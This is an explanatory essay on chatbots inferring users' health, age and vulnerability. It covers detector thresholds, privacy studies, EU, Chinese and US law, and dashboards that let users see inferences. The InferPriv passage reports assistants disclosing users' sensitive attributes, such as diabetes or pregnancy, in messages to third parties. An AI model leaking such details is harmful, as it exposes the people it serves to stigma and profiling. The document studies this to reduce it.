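For a flagged user, p is the detector's positive predictive value, not its sensitivity. In the earlier suicide example that value was 12%, so acting makes sense only if a miss does more than seven times as much harm as a false alarm.

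When the probability is middling, the best response is often to ask. A question has little downside and can change the probability. If the widow answers that her sister is staying with her and she only wants to sleep, the probability falls. If she says she has been counting the tablets, it rises far enough to justify much stronger action. She might not answer truthfully, but the chatbot would still know more.

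### Adjusting by degrees

The rule above assumes that a chatbot either acts or doesn't, but many changes can be made partially. Suppose 5% of a service's users are housebound, like the woman whose chatbot kept suggesting clubs. Let x be the share of the chatbot's suggestions that a person can follow without leaving home. For simplicity, assume that housebound users need x = 1 and everyone else needs x = 0. Assume also that the harm to a user is the squared difference between the x they get and the x they need, so a difference of 0.5 does a quarter as much harm as a difference of 1.

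A detector catches 80% of the housebound users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 users, it catches 400 housebound people, misses 100, and wrongly flags 950 others. The service could respond in three ways:

1. It can ignore the detector and treat everyone alike. The best single setting is x = 0.05, with an average harm of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.
2. It can switch flagged users fully to x = 1 and leave everyone else at 0. The 100 missed users and the 950 wrongly flagged ones each suffer a harm of 1, so the average is 1,050 / 10,000 = 0.105.
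3. It can adjust in proportion to the probability. Of the 1,350 flagged users, 400 are housebound, so they get x ≈ 0.30. Of the 8,650 others, 100 are housebound, so they get x ≈ 0.012. The average harm is 0.038.

Full switching does more than twice as much harm as ignoring the detector. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion. The two errors are equally harmful here, so the service should switch only people who are more likely than not to be housebound, and a flagged user has a 30% chance of being housebound. With the same sensitivity, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 4% of users who aren't housebound for full switching to do less harm than ignoring it.

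The third policy does best because it uses the detector's information without treating it as certain. For users with probability p, the expected harm of a setting x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

which is lowest at x = p, where it equals p(1 − p).

The overall averages hide a conflict between the two groups of users:

| Policy | Average harm, housebound users | Average harm, other users | Average harm, everyone |
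|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| Full switching | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| In proportion | 0.59 | 0.009 | 0.038 |

Full switching is by far the best policy for housebound people, but it doesn't minimize the average loss across all users, because other users outnumber them 19 to 1. For the same reason, the developer's survey of all users hid the housebound woman's losses. A developer that gives extra weight to the worst-off users could reasonably choose full switching.

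### Why small, reversible changes tolerate more error

A wrongly flagged user suffers a harm of 1 under full switching but about 0.09 under the proportional policy, where three in ten of her suggestions are home-based and she can skip them. A restriction is more like full switching, since the novelist either has role play or doesn't.

A wrong classification can also do more harm the longer it lasts, so a long-lasting label needs better evidence at the start. A misplaced suggestion may be gone by the next message, but the novelist's restrictions continue until she verifies her age or the prediction changes. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries, which are notes about earlier warning signs, only for a limited time, so a mistaken one can't affect replies indefinitely.

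Small changes also make errors easier to find. A user who gets a mix of suggestions can say she likes going out, and the chatbot can adjust. But if the chatbot removes a feature, it can't observe what she would have done with it. ChatGPT's router is somewhere in between, because each switch is temporary but replaces the whole reply.

Sometimes a chatbot can avoid guessing. One practitioner whom Cha and colleagues interviewed suggested that instead of asking a child's age, the chatbot could explain what applies at each age and let the child find the right line. A chatbot could likewise give one suggestion for people who can get out and another for people who can't. This makes replies longer, and practitioners in the same study warned that younger children stop reading long replies.

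### Where the model breaks down

The example treats both errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that a given mismatch harms a housebound user ten times as much as it harms anyone else. The average harm is then 0.33 under the best single policy, 0.195 under full switching and 0.17 under the best graded policy, which now sets x at about 0.81 for flagged users and 0.10 for the rest. Full switching has gone from the worst option to nearly the best with the same detector, so a developer can't choose between these policies from the detector's accuracy alone.

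The advantage of partial adjustment also depends on measuring harm by the squared distance. If harm is proportional to the distance itself, setting x equal to the probability produces an average harm of 0.076, compared with 0.05 for leaving everyone at x = 0. This is because nearly everyone has a small mismatch, and small mismatches are no longer almost harmless.

Adjusting by degrees also doesn't protect a developer who gets the probability wrong. If the developer mistook the detector's 80% sensitivity for the chance that a flagged user is housebound, they would set x at 0.8 for flagged users. Average harm would rise to 0.072, which is worse than ignoring the detector. The right setting also depends on the base rate, which can change, for instance if the service becomes popular with disabled people.

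The model fails most clearly in emergencies, where a partial response may achieve nothing. An ambulance is either sent or not, so the decision is again whether to act, and a miss could do severe harm. There may also be no time to ask questions first. In one of Common Sense Media's test messages, a teenager said a friend had sent a photo of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. The testers wanted ChatGPT to ask where the friend was, but it could give the emergency number first and ask in the same reply. It wouldn't need to infer anything about the teenager to do that, since the message already describes the danger.

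## What privacy does the inference cost, and what does the law allow or require?

A chatbot that infers a diagnosis and stores it creates new personal data about the user, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a widow asks a chatbot about sleep on thirty different nights, and the system infers that she is probably depressed and stores "depression: 0.8" on her account. The company now holds a statement about her health that she never made. Learning something from her transcript requires reading it, but a computer can search for the label across millions of accounts, and whoever obtains it can act on it without reading her conversations. The label may also remain after she deletes the transcript.

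Other people could obtain the chatbot's inference about a user. Staff who review flagged conversations may see it, and so may a relative who opens the chatbot on a shared laptop and looks through its memory. A hacker could steal it, or another company could acquire it by buying the provider. Courts can also demand records. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence, even though the users had nothing to do with the dispute.

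A doctor who wrote down the same diagnosis would owe the widow confidentiality. The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but usually not to a chatbot that someone uses on their own.

### How much does one conversation give away?

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested how much of a person's profile a language model could recover from a single chat. They took 240 profiles from a national American health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to treat personal details as private and not volunteer them. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that couldn't see the profile. Another run of GPT-5.4 then read the transcript and gave up to three guesses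 for each of 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and use of counseling.

In a typical conversation, with about 12 user messages, the model's first guess was right for 6.9 of the 21 attributes, and at least one of its three guesses was right for 8.5. In the worst case, those figures were 11 and 15. That conversation revealed that the user was a married 43-year-old health practitioner who had a child at home, an anxiety disorder, and depression, and whose counseling had ended within the past year. A colleague at her hospital could probably have recognized her without a name.

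Longer chats revealed only slightly more than short ones, and on average about 40% of the profile was recovered at every level of distress. Short conversations and mild distress therefore gave users little protection.

In 239 of the 240 conversations, the model correctly guessed at least one sensitive mental health attribute when allowed three guesses at each. One of the six sensitive attributes, distress level, has only three possible values, so three different guesses are bound to include the right one. But the model's first guess about the person's mental health conditions was correct in more than 92% of conversations, so the privacy concern doesn't depend on the generous scoring.

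The simulated users may have been too open about their health. Wang and colleagues compared them with people in real counseling transcripts and found that the model could infer about nine attributes per conversation in both sets, but the attributes differed. The severity of someone's depression came up in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones, while age came up in 47% of the simulated conversations and 88% of the real ones. They conclude that their method probably overestimates the exposure of mental health details and underestimates the exposure of demographic ones.

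The study also doesn't separate what users disclosed from what the model inferred. If a simulated user wrote "I stopped seeing my therapist in March", the model got credit for recovering their counseling history. The count of 15 attributes therefore covers everything a reader could extract from the conversation, including what the user said outright. That total matters for privacy, but it doesn't show that the model inferred all 15.

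### What an assistant's messages reveal to other people

A chatbot can also reveal a user's attribute while helping them. Some assistants now write to hotels, restaurants and colleagues for their users. If an assistant asks a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies because its user has diabetes, the person handling the booking may guess the condition.

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, measured how often chatbots' replies reveal sensitive facts about the user when the task doesn't require using them. They gave five models the stored memories of ten fictional users, including three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. Another model read only the replies and guessed what was private about the user. The researchers excluded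 cases where the task required the assistant to act on the sensitive records, and they subtracted the rate of correct guesses when those records were absent.

The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of five replies named the attribute, and the share in which the attribute was among the reader's top three guesses:

| Model | Normal instructions: named | Normal instructions: guessed | Told not to overshare: named | Told not to overshare: guessed |
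|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the extra instruction, the first three models almost never named the condition, but their answers still revealed the attribute in about a sixth to a quarter of cases. A company that checked only for naming would have found almost nothing wrong. More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. With normal instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute in 4.9% of cases when it reasoned for longer, down from 18.1%, but the reader's top guess was still right in 35.4% of cases, down from 42.2%.

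These rates are higher than the risk from a single message, because a case counted if even one of five replies was revealing. The reader was also a language model told to look for private attributes, whereas someone who isn't looking for them, such as a busy hotel clerk, may not wonder why a guest wants a fridge.

The attributes came from stored records, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant has guessed them. In a variation that comes close to this, Huang and colleagues removed the name of the condition from the records but left related facts, such as a purchase of insulin. When GPT-6.1 Sol had been told not to overshare, the reader's top guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the records could name the condition. With only a bare statement such as "The person has type 1 diabetes", the figure was 14.0%. A provider therefore can't make its assistant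 discreet just by keeping diagnoses out of its memory, because details that suggest a diagnosis can also shape the reply.

Huang and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the memories a task requires, or having a second model remove revealing details from outgoing messages. The assistant could also ask a hotel whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine. If a request would still be revealing, they want the user to approve it first.

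### When does EU law treat a guess as health data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers. A chatbot's estimate that someone is depressed is also an assessment of that person.

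Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special-category data, which covers health, sexual orientation, religion, ethnic origin and a few similar matters. A company may not process such data unless a listed exception applies. Age and bereavement aren't special categories, so a note that a user is 16 or recently widowed falls under the ordinary rules, but "depressed since her husband's death" is health data.

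In its 2022 ruling in case C-184/20, the Court held that publishing information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data. Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't special-category data by itself, but readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from it.

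Two later rulings relevant to chatbots extended this reasoning. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data because a probable link to the customer's health is enough, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

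These cases make it hard to argue that a suicide-risk score isn't health data just because it is a probability or turned out to be wrong. But almost any long conversation contains something from which a reader could deduce a health condition, so the strict rules might cover most chat logs before a provider has inferred anything. The Meta ruling supports this reading, since it applies the prohibition to a whole batch of data if the company collects it together and can't separate out the sensitive items.

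In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive attribute, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling, but the Commission dropped the idea before publication. The published proposal would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system after the developer has tried to keep them out. This exception wouldn't help a provider that sets out to infer depression. The proposal will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it.

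Of the existing exceptions, explicit consent is the most practical for a chatbot, though users must agree specifically to the health inference and not just to the terms of service. Another exception protects someone's vital interests, but it usually won't cover a chatbot user at risk of suicide, because it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A third covers substantial public interest, but it must be based on EU or national law, so a provider can't declare that interest for itself.

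### Exploiting a vulnerability

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts someone's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers unintended distortion too, so a companion app that kept a disabled user paying by threatening to "leave" him could break it even if its developer never meant to manipulate him.

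The ban in Article 5 doesn't forbid inferring a vulnerability. A chatbot may infer that a user is lonely in order to answer more carefully, as long as it doesn't use the loneliness against them in the way the article prohibits. A developer might argue that detecting vulnerabilities helps the chatbot comply, although it could also comply by not manipulating anyone.

It is unclear how far the ban covers temporary states such as grief. Grief isn't a disability in the usual legal sense, which requires a long-term impairment. The Act's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, so five weeks of mourning might fall outside the ban. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques could still protect the widow, because it doesn't depend on her belonging to a vulnerable group.

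The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A chatbot that infers distress from typed words therefore falls outside it, even if a voice system would reach the same conclusion. The Act bans emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes, and classifies other uses as high-risk.

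### China drops an express duty to assess emotions

Chinese regulators initially proposed requiring the kind of profiling that EU law restricts. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would have required providers to be able to recognize a user's state and, while protecting privacy, assess the user's emotions and dependence on the service. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese policy discussions of the risks of such services frequently cited the American case against Character.AI.

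The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026. They no longer contain that sentence, as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's complete Japanese translation, makes clear:

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General monitoring | Assess users' emotions and dependence | Promptly identify safety risks that users face |
| Suicide or self-harm | Staff take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
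| Minors | Move suspected minors to a minor mode | Move users identified as minors to a minor mode |
| Details at registration | A guardian or emergency contact for minors and older people | Age and a guardian or emergency contact, among other necessary details, for users generally |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any interaction data | Separate consent only for interaction data that are sensitive personal information |

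Providers must still detect signs of distress and dependence. If they find that a user has extreme mood swings, they must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If they find signs of excessive dependence, they must remind the user that the replies come from an AI. On their own, these duties might reward a provider for not looking, but other articles require providers to be able to warn of dependence and to report on how they identify users in extreme states. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) summarizes this as a duty to "detect emotional distress".

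The change of wording still matters, because a provider can look for danger without scoring every user's mood. It could, for example, check each message for a suicide threat and use a timer to give the reminder that the rules require after every two hours of continuous use. The draft would have required providers to assess users' degree of dependence, which would have been hard without a record of each user's behavior over time.

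The final rules also rely more on what users disclose, since they direct providers to collect ages and contacts at registration. This reduces guesswork, but a provider then holds the name of someone to call even for a user who has never shown any sign of distress.

Privacy protection became weaker in one respect. Under the draft, a provider needed separate consent to train on any of a user's conversations. Now it needs that consent only for the sensitive parts, so it first has to sort the conversations by whether they contain sensitive information, which is a form of inference about users.

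Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar services if they involve no ongoing emotional interaction. The firm thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China. Where other laws set no penalty, fines run from about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or refusal to correct them, and up to about $30,000 for harm to someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop providing the service.

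The Chinese legal researchers 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the final rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They want regulators to add mental state, which would protect a severely depressed 40-year-old whom rules for minors and older people miss. This would require more profiling, because somebody would have to find out which users are severely depressed.

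### Knowing and not knowing in American law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the main federal children's privacy law, requires a parent's verifiable consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed to children and to any other service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, doesn't require general-audience services to investigate their users' ages, so a company can avoid some duties by not finding out how old its users are.

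The law has not settled what counts as knowledge when only software has processed the conversation. If a child types "i am 9 years old", as in the University of California tests, the language model can use that statement even though no employee has seen it. Whether an age-prediction score counts is even less certain. OpenAI's system estimates whether a user is under 18, so it may flag a 15-year-old and a 10-year-old in the same way, but COPPA covers only the 10-year-old.

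A service that checks whether a user is a child may have to collect a child's data before it knows it needs a parent's consent, which discourages services from checking. The FTC reduced this disincentive in February 2026. It said it would not enforce COPPA against general-audience services that collect data solely to determine age, if they use the data for nothing else, delete it promptly and meet some other conditions. Companies also had until April 2026 to comply with an updated COPPA rule, which adds voiceprints and other biometric identifiers to the protected information and forbids keeping children's data indefinitely.

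California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and avoid certain sexual content. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including users' personal information. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

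New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025. According to William Fry's *China’s Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*, the law requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicide risk, refer users to crisis services, and repeatedly disclose that they aren't human.

The word "express" in the California law limits how much a provider has to infer. A chatbot can comply by responding to "I want to kill myself" without estimating the suicide risk of a widow who writes only about sleep. The law's provisions for minors have the same weakness as COPPA, because a provider that never learns a user's age doesn't "know" that the user is a minor.

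A second California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, tries to solve this through disclosure. As enacted in 2025, it will require operating systems to send apps a user's age bracket from January 2027, based on the age entered when someone sets up the device. A developer that receives this signal will count as having actual knowledge of the user's age bracket. The chatbot company then wouldn't need to infer a child's age bracket from her homework questions, provided her parent entered her real age.

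Some American privacy laws also cover inferences. California's general privacy law counts inferences about a person's characteristics or psychological trends as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile. Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning. A provider serving the whole country may therefore have to detect suicidal statements under New York law and, in Washington, get consent for health inferences unless it can show that they are necessary for a service the user requested.

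### Must protection mean profiling?

Laws that protect vulnerable users encourage a provider to infer more about its users, but privacy laws discourage this. If a provider fails to detect that a teenager is suicidal, her parents may sue. But if it scores every user for suicide risk, it processes health data about millions of people, nearly all of whom were never in danger.

Supporters of detection can reply that not labelling users doesn't prevent the inference. Language models pick up cues about their users anyway, as the experiments with miso soup and film recommendations showed, and the provider already has the transcript. If the law discouraged explicit risk scores, the chatbot would still treat a grieving user differently, but there would be no score to inspect or check for accuracy. The user would lose the helpline referral and gain little privacy. Supporters can also argue that protecting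 a user's health record doesn't help if the user dies that night.

Defenders of privacy can answer that a passing influence on one reply is much less dangerous than a record that outlasts the conversation. A stored score meant to help someone could later affect which advertisements they see or what a lawyer learns in a custody case. Most of these records would also be false. The suicide classifier in the earlier example flagged 11,335 people per million users, of whom 9,985 were not at risk. Llama's guesses from chat histories were much less accurate for some groups, so false records might be concentrated in those groups. If users learn about these records, those who most need to confide in someone may stop doing so.

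I think the second argument is more convincing as a case against keeping inferences, and the first as a case against forbidding them. The two sides disagree less than it seems about emergencies, because a chatbot can respond to what the user has just written. They mainly disagree about conclusions that require a user's history, such as growing dependence or a slow decline over several weeks.

EU lawmakers settled one version of the conflict in favor of privacy. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to protect them, but states that platforms don't have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. This rule applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot. Still, it shows that a law can require protection and specify how much profiling that duty justifies. A platform can comply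 by making the default version safe for everyone, though adults then face some restrictions meant for minors.

### Inference that leaves no record

Some inferences could run on the user's own device. A small classifier on the widow's phone might scan her message and display a helpline without sending the company anything about the result. The phone could also estimate whether she is an adult and send only a yes or no. The provider would still receive her messages if the chatbot itself ran on its servers. Running the whole chatbot on the phone would keep her messages private too, but the model would have to be smaller and would probably be less capable.

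A provider could also make the inference on its servers and discard it within minutes. On a service with a million users, the same classifier produces 11,335 flags a week. If the company keeps each flag for a year, it will have about 589,000 on file at any time, including repeated flags for the same person, and about 519,000 of them will be wrong. If it keeps each flag for a day, it will have about 1,600 on file. Deleting flags sooner doesn't make the classifier more accurate, but it leaves far fewer wrong flags for a hacker or a court order to expose.

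The GDPR covers processing however briefly it lasts, so a provider needs a lawful basis for a health inference even if it deletes the inference a second later. Deleting the inference quickly makes it easier for the provider to argue that it collected no more than it needed. But deletion doesn't change what the provider knew at the time, which could matter under COPPA if the system had identified a user as nine years old and continued the conversation.

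As a compromise, Wang and colleagues propose an "inference-minimizing mode" that users could switch on before discussing something sensitive. It would limit how far the system combines information from different messages, keep sensitive attributes out of personalization, and give users more control over storage. But a user in danger who turned it on might miss a warning that depends on earlier messages.

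Discarding everything can also make users less safe. A phone that sends nothing can't alert a trusted contact or refer a doubtful case to a human reviewer. Outsiders can't measure how often a detector misreads Black or older users if its results are deleted immediately, although volunteers could agree to have theirs kept for an audit. And a classifier that keeps no record of earlier messages can't detect the change when a man who has mentioned his late wife every evening since August begins giving away his possessions. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant for cases like his, but as long as a summary exists, the company holds a note about his state of mind that he didn't write.

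## Can users see, refuse or correct what a chatbot infers about them?

EU law lets a provider infer a user's health if the user explicitly consents, but a click on "I agree" is poor evidence that anyone has accepted a particular inference. For the widow who can't sleep to consent in any meaningful sense to a depression estimate, four things would have to be true:

1. She knows that the chatbot makes such inferences.
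2. She can find out what it has inferred about her.
3. She knows what the inference changes, such as which questions the chatbot will now refuse.
4. She can say no and keep using the chatbot.

A line in the terms of service about "personalizing your experience" at best discloses that the chatbot makes inferences about users, without letting them refuse or correct those inferences. It also comes too early, because users can't know at sign-up what their messages will suggest months later. They can agree in advance to a kind of inference, but they can judge a particular one only after the system makes it, so they also need a chance to object then.

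Refusal also has a technical limit, because a company can switch off a classifier or delete a label but can't easily stop a language model from picking up cues while it writes. In practice, refusal would have to mean that the provider stores no conclusion about the user and doesn't use one to restrict or route their conversations.

### Do people know what their messages reveal?

People might not need to be told what a model infers from their messages if they could predict it themselves. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 American adults could make such predictions. Each participant read four short texts that a language model had written in the style of online comments. Each text gave away only one of eight attributes, such as age, income or occupation, and participants judged how likely a model was to infer each of the eight.

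Participants spotted that attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

The researchers also calculated a score that gives half its weight to spotting the right attribute and half to ruling out the other seven. The average was 0.58, which they compare with 0.4 for random answers. Someone who ignored the text and always answered "unlikely" would set a stricter baseline of 0.5, because they would miss every revealed attribute but rule out all the others.

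The researchers then told participants which attribute the text revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in place. For example, one text came from a taxi driver who said people respected him more for driving them around, and a participant changed this to giving them rides. Replacing a detail with something vaguer worked better, as when someone changed "MBA" to "my degree".

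Real users would probably find it harder to hide an attribute by rewriting their messages, since nobody tells them which attribute to hide. If they ask ChatGPT for help, they also have to send it the original message. Rewriting can't help the widow much, because her question about sleeping after her husband's death makes little sense if she leaves out the death. But the participants were protecting invented people and might have tried harder to protect themselves.

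### What people think of inferences about themselves

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chats. Participants exported their histories, and a research tool extracted facts from the messages, inferred things the user hadn't stated, and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each person chose one inference from each of six categories, such as relationships, goals and psychological traits. The tool then added the remaining inference in each category that it ranked most sensitive. Participants rated the resulting 215 inferences on several scales from 1 to 5.

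Most participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort rating was 4.0, and they judged 77% of the inferences accurate. Yet 14 of the 18 rated their comfort with at least one inference as 1 or 2. Comfort was lowest for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.74, compared with 3.17 for intrusive inferences that didn't surprise people. When the tool suggested that one woman might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected anyone to work it out from what she had written.

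Some inferences troubled people because they were wrong. For example, the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted into ChatGPT as a fact about the participant. Others were accurate but unwelcome, including one drawn from legal records that related to a participant's gender identity. Of the 37 inferences that people found uncomfortable and judged for accuracy, they considered 22 inaccurate and 15 accurate. A button for correcting mistakes would not have helped with those 15, about four in ten.

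Participants wanted several controls:

- to correct or withdraw a wrong inference
- to keep an accurate one but restrict who could use it
- to let one expire when it concerned only a single task or moment
- to approve any sharing with outside companies

People's comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it. Average comfort was 3.75 if the chatbot's provider used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if other companies' tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Some people feared that advertisers would exploit vulnerabilities such as health conditions.

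Monteiro and colleagues propose showing users each inference when the system makes it, along with the messages that support it, and letting them accept or reject it. They concede that this takes more effort than setting standing preferences, and that standing preferences ignore the context of a particular chat.

The comfort figures may overstate how comfortable users are with chatbots' inferences. The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and people willing to put their chat histories through a research tool are probably less worried about privacy than most. The inferences came from that tool, so they aren't necessarily the ones ChatGPT makes. Nobody in the study lost a feature or got a refusal because of an inference, and a person who didn't mind seeing "possibly depressed" on a list might object strongly once it changed the chatbot's answers.

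### TalkTuner, an early dashboard

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes TalkTuner, a chatbot Harvard researchers built in 2024 that let users see and change what it inferred about them. Beside the conversation, it displayed Llama 2's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status, each with a confidence percentage. Users could override an estimate, for example by setting "male" to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrote its answer.

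Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used TalkTuner to choose a party outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise routine. After six messages, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over whole conversations, the estimates were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

The controls let people see how the estimates changed the chatbot's answers, which a list of labels can't show. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socio-economic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. A woman found that she got better answers when she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings "didn't actually match my profile". Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.0).

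Six participants said seeing the estimates could be uncomfortable, especially when the estimates were wrong. Correcting them can be unpleasant too, since a poor user would have to label herself as poor to get suitable advice. The problem would be worse on a dashboard with a slider for suicide risk.

The study was small, and TalkTuner's percentages came from probes that may have partly detected wording rather than what the model had inferred about the user. But the controls did change the answers. When the researchers steered the model towards opposite groups, GPT-4 could tell the two answers apart for at least 93% of test questions on each attribute.

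A later project turned the display around, to show the chatbot's behavior instead of a profile of the user. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, measured six traits in Llama 3.1, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree). For each trait, they subtracted the model's average activations when it showed the opposite from its average activations when it showed the trait. With v as the result and a as the activations just before a reply, the score is

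score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A chart of the six scores changed with every message.

In an experiment by Karny and colleagues with 246 people, those who saw a chart were better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behavior, and less overconfident about their predictions. The gain was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and an updating chart helped more than a fixed one. The researchers didn't test whether the chart led anyone to leave a harmful conversation. But it could show a lonely user that the chatbot was becoming more sycophantic, without the system first inferring that she was lonely.

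### How ChatGPT's age setting measures up

ChatGPT's age prediction is a useful test of the four requirements because OpenAI explains it publicly and gives users a setting for it. The table compares the requirements with OpenAI's help page:

| Requirement | What ChatGPT offers | What the help page doesn't offer |
|---|---|---|
| Know that an inference is made | An email and a prompt for users it moves into the teen version | A notice for adults whose prediction changes nothing |
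| See the inference | An age category in the account settings | The probability, or the signals behind it |
| Know what it changes | A general list of reduced content | A sign that the prediction altered a particular reply |
| Refuse and keep the service | Verification through Persona, or an objection by email | A switch that turns prediction off |

The setting shows only whether ChatGPT treats the account as under 18 or as 18 and over. An adult classified as under 18 can see the mistake, but she can't tell whether her late hours or her questions about school caused it.

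Verification would stop the predictions, but not every account offers it. According to the help page, the option doesn't appear in the age setting for accounts already identified as 18 or older, so some correctly classified adults seem to have no way to stop the predictions except by emailing OpenAI. Their predictions continue, and a later one could put them in the teen version.

Users who can verify their age must choose between continued analysis of how they use ChatGPT and a single identity check, and could reasonably prefer either. TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca* reports that many misclassified adults are bothered by having to hand over more personal data to disprove a guess. OpenAI could also let adults who don't mind the teen restrictions accept them and turn off age prediction.

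Users also need to know what the check involves before they can consent to it. When age prediction launched, Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticized OpenAI for describing Persona as an identity-verification service without using plain terms such as "biometrics" or "facial recognition". OpenAI's current help page does call the process age verification and explains that the selfie is a live photo of the user's face.

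People who refuse to verify their age can generally keep using ChatGPT with the teen restrictions. Italy was an exception in February 2026, when PC Gamer's *Following Discord's suit, OpenAI will also predict your age* quoted a rule that users there had to verify within 60 days of being asked or lose certain features. OpenAI's current page no longer includes that rule, but it says that anyone who gets a separate notice requiring verification should follow the deadline in that notice.

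ChatGPT comes closest to meeting the second requirement and furthest from meeting the fourth. It still gives users more control than OpenAI's September 2025 routing of emotional conversations, which subscribers couldn't turn off.

### A child, a crisis and an unwelcome truth

A 13-year-old who has told ChatGPT that she is 19 will object to any estimate that she is 13. If her objection were enough to overturn the estimate, age prediction would protect only children who wanted protection. OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. That is a reason to limit her right to refuse, but not to hide the inference from her. ChatGPT can still tell her that it is treating her as a minor and what this changes. A parent could consent for her, though that works badly for a child who is afraid of the parent. Unlike most inferred traits, age can be proved with a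 document, so a provider can require evidence and still let most adults correct a mistake.

An adult in acute crisis should not have to read about data processing before getting an emergency number. A provider could instead ask all its users in advance what they would want it to do in a crisis. OpenAI's trusted contact feature works this way, because the adult chooses the contact beforehand. During a crisis, the chatbot could tell the user that it is worried and why, for example because she mentioned counting her tablets. She would then know what it had concluded and could correct it. A risk score alone would be less informative and might frighten her.

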